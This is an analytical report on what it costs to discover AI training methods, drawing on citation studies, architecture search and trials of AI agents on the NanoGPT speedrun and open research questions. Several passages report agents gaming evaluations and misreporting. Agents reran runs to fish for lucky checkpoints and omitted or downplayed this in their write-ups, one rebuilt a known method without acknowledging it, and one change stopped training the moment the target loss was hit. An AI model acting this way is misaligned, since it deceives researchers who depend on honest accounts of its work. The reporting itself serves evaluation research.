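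CVPR received 16,092 submissions, so its data on rejected papers should be far better than the 600 or so from ICLR. The organisers promised a full report in the *Main Conference Program* (2026), which states that reviewers did not see the forms. Hardware could therefore have affected reviewers only through the papers themselves, for instance through better results or more thorough comparisons. But famous groups have other advantages besides more chips, and a correlation between compute and acceptance can't separate their effects.

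### What papers leave out about their hardware

All these figures depend on what authors choose to report. By Hao's count, only 16.5 per cent of papers on large models give the number of GPUs, but that count is too low because the software missed some of the numbers. Authors in the survey supplied a number for 288 of the 312 papers. Two researchers who read the papers found a number in 172 of them, and the software found one in only 116, so it missed about a third. If it missed the same share in all papers on large models, about a quarter of them state how many GPUs they used.

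Reporting is better in language processing, and it is improving. The share of papers that give both the chip model and the number of chips rose from about 15 per cent in 2020 to 49 per cent in 2025.

The GPU counts printed in papers are often too low. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with the author's own answer. The author had used more GPUs than the paper reported in 46.4 per cent of cases and fewer in 15 per cent, and the rest matched. Some authors explained that they had left experiments out of the final paper. Others had used several clusters and reported only the one on which they ran most of the experiments. Hao and colleagues don't say how large the differences were, so their result can't be used to correct estimates of what a project cost.

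The true rate of under-reporting may be higher. The software found a GPU count in 37 per cent of the surveyed papers, more than twice the rate for all papers, so the people who answered the survey were probably more careful about reporting than most.

Missing compute figures would do little harm if papers omitted them at random. Chen and colleagues tested this as far as they could and found that whether a paper involved a company or several institutions hardly predicted whether it described its chips. Their test can't show whether authors with very large or very small machines are less likely to report them. It also can't detect compute that belongs to someone else. A paper whose experiments consist of querying a commercial model online may depend on an enormous amount of compute and report none.

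A more basic problem is that neither study measured how much compute anyone used. Chen's measure gives the same score to a team that runs eight A100s for an hour and a team that runs them for 123 days, the length of the median project in Hao's survey, although the second team uses almost 3,000 times as many operations. Chen and colleagues tried to measure actual use in 240 papers that named their GPUs. Only 92 gave any sign of it, such as the running time or the number of runs, and nobody could convert this information to a common unit.

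Errors of this kind usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, because papers that used the same amount of compute are given different values. The link between citations and actual compute could therefore be stronger than 3.52 points for each tenfold increase.

### Rich groups differ in other ways

Other errors make the effect of compute on influence look larger than it is. Groups with many chips usually also have more engineers, more data, better-known authors and more publicity, any of which could attract citations.

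Company funding shows how large these combined advantages can be. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and identified the funders from the acknowledgements. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 per cent of the papers with company funding were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. This threefold gap between company and other funding is much wider than the 1.59-fold gap Chen found between papers with the most hardware and the rest. The two comparisons use different thresholds, but it seems unlikely that chips explain most of company funding's advantage.

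Gnewuch and colleagues also found that company-funded papers cite one another more than they cite other work, which can raise their citation counts without wider influence. But the preference was only about 2 per cent, so it can't account for much of the gap.

Chen and colleagues tried to control for reputation in 2,077 papers, using data on the authors' earlier citations, the team's publishing experience and the visibility of its institutions. When they added these factors to the regression, along with some details of how the organisations collaborated, the estimated gain associated with ten times the hardware fell from 3.13 to 2.74 points. The added factors explained about 4 per cent of the variation in citation rankings, over ten times as much as hardware did.

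The remaining 2.74 points could come from something nobody measured, such as the team's skill. Citations can also lead to more compute, because a group whose papers are widely cited finds it easier to win grants and buy chips.

### Citations and better training methods

Few of the papers in these studies are about training methods. In Hao's sample, 47 per cent mainly propose an algorithm and 32 per cent are studies of existing models, but only 13 per cent concern pretraining. Chen's sample includes everything that appears at a language conference, including work on sentiment analysis. A result that holds across all these papers may not hold for the few that try to make training more efficient.

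A citation doesn't measure a gain in performance. Researchers may cite a paper because they used its test questions, compared their own method with it, or needed an example for their introduction, even if it made nobody's training run cheaper. Recognition can also come late. Developers were slow to adopt multi-query attention, which mainly benefits large models, so its influence in the first few years after 2019 would have been a poor guide to its later use.

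Conferences don't select for methods that work at large scale, and for at least one this is deliberate. COLM, a conference on language models, asks reviewers in its guidelines to consider that most researchers lack large-scale compute. It accepts the risk that some small-scale results will fail on larger models, because otherwise only the richest labs could take part. This policy is sensible for a conference, but it means that acceptance there is no sign that a method would interest a company training a very large model.

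The most important gap in the evidence is for papers that used the most compute. Gnewuch and colleagues point out that companies such as OpenAI and Mistral publish mostly through their own channels. The share of papers with company funding fell from 11 per cent in 2020 to 9 per cent in 2022, possibly because other large companies were starting to do the same. Among the papers that Chen and colleagues could measure, only 5 per cent reported more than about 6,000 trillion operations per second, equivalent to six H100s.

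These studies therefore compare people who have one chip with people who have a few dozen. Within that range, more hardware helps a little, and a group with four GPUs can write an influential paper. This is compatible with the view that discovery takes the resources of a leading lab, because that view is about methods for the largest models. Testing those methods takes thousands of chips, and companies often don't publish the results.

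### Better data

A better measure of influence would be the compute that a method saves the people who use it. If a method has a compute-equivalent gain of G, a developer who uses it in a run costing C would have needed G × C to reach the same performance without it. The saving is

(G − 1) × C

added up over every run that uses the method. Suppose one method has a gain of only 1.05, but developers use it in runs costing $100 million. It saves $5 million. Another method has a gain of 2, but is used only in runs costing $1 million, and saves $1 million. Either might have more citations.

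Every method in Barnett's catalogue influenced a real model, but the catalogue gives them all the same weight. A few entries have both a cost and an estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Transformer improved efficiency 352-fold and the Chinchilla rule improved it 3.7-fold. The published experiments cost about $75 for the Transformer and $197,000 for the Chinchilla rule, or about $9 and $104,000 for each doubling of efficiency. The Transformer's gain is an extrapolation and both costs leave out unpublished runs, but tenfold errors in each would not close a gap of more than ten-thousandfold. Two methods can't establish a pattern, but they do show that what a discovery costs can be almost unrelated to its value.

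A proper study would also need to measure each method's gain at several model sizes, with the old recipe tuned as carefully as the new one, and the total compute each project used. It would have to include a sample of methods that nobody adopted, because a list of successes isn't enough to tell whether teams with more compute succeed more often or just try more ideas.

The CVPR form could supply some of this data. In one optional part, authors can report the compute needed to reproduce their main result and its improvement over the strongest existing method. In another, they can report the total compute used in development, including failed attempts. If most authors completed both parts, researchers could compare compute and improvement across thousands of projects, including rejected ones.

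However, only the questions about hardware are compulsory, and authors can decline to answer even those if they explain why. CVPR accepts proprietary constraints and competition as reasons, so the companies with the largest machines can easily opt out. The organisers also promised to delete the link between each form and its paper in December 2026, six months after the conference. This may have made authors more willing to answer, but after the deletion nobody can check which projects led to methods that developers adopted. Asking authors for permission to keep the link would avoid this problem at the next conference.

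## What automated search and AI agents do to the cost

People devised nearly all the methods described so far and wrote the code to test them. Software that did this work cheaply could lower the cost of discovering a new method even as each experiment gets more expensive. Engineers have tried to build such software for a decade, first as programs that search a fixed set of options and more recently as AI agents, which are language models that write code, launch experiments and read the results with little supervision.

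### Searches with a known price

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published neural architecture search, a method in which one network proposes designs for another and learns from their scores. Their search trained 12,800 designs to classify small pictures, using 800 GPUs for 28 days, or about 540,000 GPU-hours. The best design misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test pictures, 0.09 percentage points fewer than a similar design made by hand. Strubell and colleagues calculated that a 2019 search for a better Transformer cost at least $150,000 in rented computing and raised the best English-to-German translation score by 0.1 points.

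Most of this compute went to training designs from scratch and then discarding them. In 2018 a group including Zoph and Le cut a search to less than a day on a single GPU, about a thousandth of the earlier compute, by having all the candidates share one set of parameters.

In 2023 Google researchers found the optimiser Lion with an evolutionary search, which randomly changed a population of short programs and kept the ones that trained small models best. The search took about 3,000 chip-days on an old generation of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. An H100 is rated about 22 times as fast, so the same computation would cost roughly $6,500 today. Lion stores one running average for each parameter, while AdamW stores two, and Google reported that Lion cut the compute for training some image generators by a factor of up to 2.3. On language models it did about as well as AdamW or slightly better. Meta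 and DeepSeek both used AdamW for the large models they trained in 2024.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a reinforcement-learning rule that it had found by search. The search trained game-playing programs on 57 Atari games and adjusted the rule until they learned better. The resulting rule beat the best hand-designed rules on those games. The search ran on 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours, which comes to about $8,000 at the same conversion. Neither price includes paying the engineers who decided what to search over and built the search system.

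ASI-ARCH, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also chooses what to search over. It ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU-hours and produced 105 new forms of linear attention, according to AI Central's *Self-Improvement*. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $40,000, or about $380 per design. These designs did well in controlled tests, as Gated DeltaNet had before Alibaba ran its own experiments on mixtures. A developer would still have to pay to find out which of them work in a large model.

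### What a 1 per cent gain costs people

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which Muon first proved effective, allows a direct comparison between people and agents. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In July 2026 METR estimated how much human labour these records had taken.

METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. Together, these records made training 9.8 per cent faster and took 142 hours, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. For the whole contest, METR had a language model read the code changes and estimate how many hours they took. The model's estimates for the six known cases were too low, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58. This gives about 16 hours for each 1 per cent, which at $150 an hour costs $2,400. METR rounds this up to $2,500.

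All the records together took about 1,650 hours, or $250,000. Roughly the first $50,000 bought most of the speedup, at about $200 for each 1 per cent, because early contributors mostly borrowed existing techniques. After that, contributors had to invent more, and an original change took about eight times as many hours per 1 per cent as a borrowed one.

From then on, contributors cut the remaining time by 57 per cent, equivalent to about 84 successive cuts of 1 per cent, for about $200,000. That is about $2,400 per cut, and METR found no rise between the start and end of this period. If discoveries in this contest were getting harder, as Bloom and Jones found in other industries, the later cuts should have cost more.

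METR doubts that the labor needed for a given speedup would stay constant over a wider range, since the evidence covers only about one doubling of speed. The hour estimates are also rough. For one record, the language model's estimate was about 7 hours, while the contributor remembered 40. The estimates also leave out general thinking and discussion. One contributor with 18 records put that time at about 500 hours over the year, though METR's main text says several days. Spread over those records, 500 hours would add 28 hours to each, more than the interview average of 24.

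The contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPU time across all their records, mostly on a single chip. For the one with 18 records, that is about $170 a record, compared with $3,600 for 24 hours of labour. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them told METR. This supports the modest-resources view for models of 124 million parameters, for which a full test takes under two minutes on eight chips.

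### The expenditure horizon

METR then gave the contest to agents. Each of six models started from the March 2026 record, which trains in about 86 seconds. Each could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days on model fees and chip time.

METR summarised each run by its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. In an invented example, an agent finds a 1 per cent speedup for $1,000 and then nothing more, while a person needs $2,500 for each 1 per cent. With $1,000, the agent achieves 1 per cent and the person 0.4 per cent. With $2,500, both achieve 1 per cent, so the horizon is $2,500. With $10,000, the person achieves 4 per cent and the agent still only 1 per cent. The cheapest approach at that budget is to spend the first $1,000 on the agent and the rest on the person, which saves $1,500 compared with using the person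 alone.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their recipes. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent faster, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made it about 1 per cent faster, gains equal to one or two ordinary human contributions. At the full $10,000, a 1.5 per cent gain works out to about $6,700 per 1 per cent, more than twice the human cost.

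The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of what people cost.

| Assumed human cost of a 1 per cent gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If METR missed three quarters of the human effort, Opus 4.8 was better value than a person at every budget in the trial. That is plausible, given the 500 uncounted hours and the published research that contributors used for free.

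In most of the runs, experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost. Using 32 chips for five days takes 3,840 chip-hours, which costs about $7,700 at $2 an hour. For people doing the same work, chips made up about 5 per cent of the total cost. METR attributes part of this difference to its own set-up, because the agents had all the chips all the time and ran many wasteful experiments. But it doesn't think a less wasteful set-up would change the horizons much, since the agents had mostly stopped finding anything.

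METR compares the stall to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, and a second agent of the same kind can reach only the same ones, so running the agent twice does not double the gain. People pick more slowly but reach higher. On this account, an agent's value depends on how much work agents have already done on a recipe, and the March record already included some AI contributions. A stronger model would bring a new burst of cheap gains and then stall too.

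According to the logs, GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them different values of the same few settings. Its best idea came from timing the training steps and noticing that the software was slow to load data. The contest's maintainer called this the "coolest one" of the agents' changes. The maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas, but these accounted for only 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. One of the rejected changes stopped training the first time the loss reached the target.

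METR measured agents working alone. A person who lets an agent do the tuning might get more from the same budget than either could separately, but nobody has measured this on the speedrun.

### Agents with more left to find

Agents do much better when the starting recipe is further from the record. The AI start-up Prime Intellect has tested them on another track of the speedrun, where contestants may change only the optimiser, its settings and the model's starting values. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss.

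Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran about 10,000 experiments on idle chips. The experiments took about 14,000 hours on H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. The best recipe needed 2,930 steps against the human record of 2,990, a gain of 2 per cent for about $28,000 of compute. The agents had also been reading the human contestants' latest entries, and the company's staff stepped in about 100 times. In one phase, when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents failed to improve on the baseline.

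In August 2026 Prime Intellect ran a larger trial without internet access, which it reports in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It made 153 runs with 18 models, each run on eight H200s, starting from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut the count to 2,726, closing 82 per cent of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 36 per cent and GPT-5.5 8 per cent.

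Fable 5's best run lasted 8.7 days, or about 1,670 chip-hours, which would cost $3,300. It cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, equivalent to 19 successive cuts of 1 per cent at about $180 each. That excludes model fees and the runs that Prime Intellect abandoned after a day, but it is close to the $200 per cut that people on the main track spent while they were borrowing known techniques. The agent was doing similar work, since none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the lack of new methods was due to the contest or the models.

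Nearly all the models proposed the same ideas, but they differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped a whole family of methods after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was wrong. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests, retried old failures after the recipe had changed, and removed components that had stopped helping. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately and found some that helped together. These habits, which good human researchers share, raised the yield of the same eight chips roughly tenfold between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, though Fable 5 also ran for much longer.

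### Matching a method the agents had not seen

The speedrun rewards small adjustments to an existing recipe. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could develop a whole method. For comparison they chose self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got a strong existing recipe to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour.

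Sol's method reached 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training greatly, and at equal training time the part that followed the rules reached 15 per cent. It also seemed to copy earlier techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both agents reran almost identical training runs to get a lucky result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Owen and Bye had to check each result themselves. Anyone who uses such agents for research has to spend researcher hours on this checking, which the GPU budget does not show.

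GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before the write-up was finished, and both had evidently learned of SDPO in training. They did better but still fell short of the original. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5 also fell short in a separate test, when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. So even an agent that knows the idea can fail at the tuning and debugging needed to make it work. These tests covered only one method, and the agents might have done better or worse on another.

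### Research questions without a score

In all these trials the agents had a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a trial without one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, and the original researchers graded the results as reviewers would. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training examples. Neither concerns a training method, but both called for steps that any new method requires, from choosing hypotheses to deciding what evidence would settle them.

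Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees, and separate GPU credits. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found nothing, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents handled the engineering on their own. They read the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had polled twelve collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered on this point had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

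The agents failed without using up their budgets, in runs that cost $1,130 and $1,235, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. They started with their most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when they saw no results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When its reviewing software repeatedly rejected its drafts, it added caveats.

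An agent that saves compute in this way can throw out the right idea, just as a test on a small model can throw out a method that works only at larger scale. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. But the graders also had reason to be interested, and they considered a few minor results relevant.

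### Telling progress from luck

Agents can produce candidate improvements far faster than anyone can confirm them. Two training runs with the same recipe give slightly different losses, because the starting weights are random and GPU arithmetic is not exactly repeatable. Averaging over n runs shrinks the random error by a factor of √n, so confirming a gain half as large takes four times as many runs.

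Trying many variants makes it more likely that the best result is due to luck. If none of GPT-5.5's 650 variants had any real benefit and each had been run once, the best would still have looked about three standard deviations better than the average. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were picking out lucky results of this kind in METR's trial.

Ren (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, found the same difficulty in systems that improve an agent's prompts and stored skills rather than its training. Across seven systems and six models, some of the proposed changes helped, but the selection step was no better than chance at telling them from harmful ones. Errors therefore built up from round to round, and generating more ideas would not have improved these systems much.

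In the speedrun, it is cheap to check whether an improvement is just luck. A run of 86 seconds on eight chips costs about 40 cents, so METR could repeat each claimed improvement at least 40 times for about $15. On a training run of 10²³ FLOP, which costs $187,000, even the eight repeats that the speedrun usually requires would cost $1.5 million. Companies have to accept weaker evidence at that size, so an agent that produces many marginal improvements is of little use to them.

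Good experimental design lowers the cost slightly. In 42 runs of Prime Intellect's August trial, agents discovered without being told that results vary much less when they repeat a recipe from the same random starting point than when they change the starting point. Comparing two recipes from the same starting point therefore reveals smaller differences for the same money.

Trials of agents at more realistic sizes are starting to appear, and they are expensive. One test in a collection OpenRSI is assembling has agents develop a pretraining recipe on models of up to 2.5 billion parameters. A single run takes 18,432 H100-hours, which costs about $37,000. A post-training task takes 20,864 H100-hours. Running each of 18 models three times on the pretraining task would cost about $2 million.

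### Ideas, code and experiments at OpenAI

Companies report on stronger models and real projects, but they choose what to release. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page safety document for the release does not mention this. In November OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a longer account of its agents' work.

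Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the rise may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave the agents. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

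People still came up with most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The post-training researchers still attributed every idea they named to people. These are a few staff members' recollections, but they suggest that agents had begun to contribute to methods in a way the summer's public trials did not detect.

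Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher who runs them reached a record in August, which OpenAI linked to its agents and a larger supply of chips. The agents have also become more expensive to run. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, about four times as much as in mid-August. Eight hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour would cost half as much, $1,200. OpenAI pays less than its list prices, but the agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

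OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers are only a rough guide to how far agents can make up for scarce compute.

How agents change the total cost depends on the kind of project. By the earlier estimates, the typical published project takes at most $420,000 of labour and $24,000 of chip time. If agents halved the labour, they would save $210,000, and the team could run three times as many experiments for another $48,000. A method like the median one from 2024 takes the same labour but about $670,000 of compute, so running a third more experiments would use up the whole saving. The team might also find more methods that work, so the cost per method could still fall.

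Neither sum includes the cost of the agents. If four people worked for 88 days and used agents at the median rate at OpenAI, the agents would cost $845,000 at list prices, twice what the people cost.
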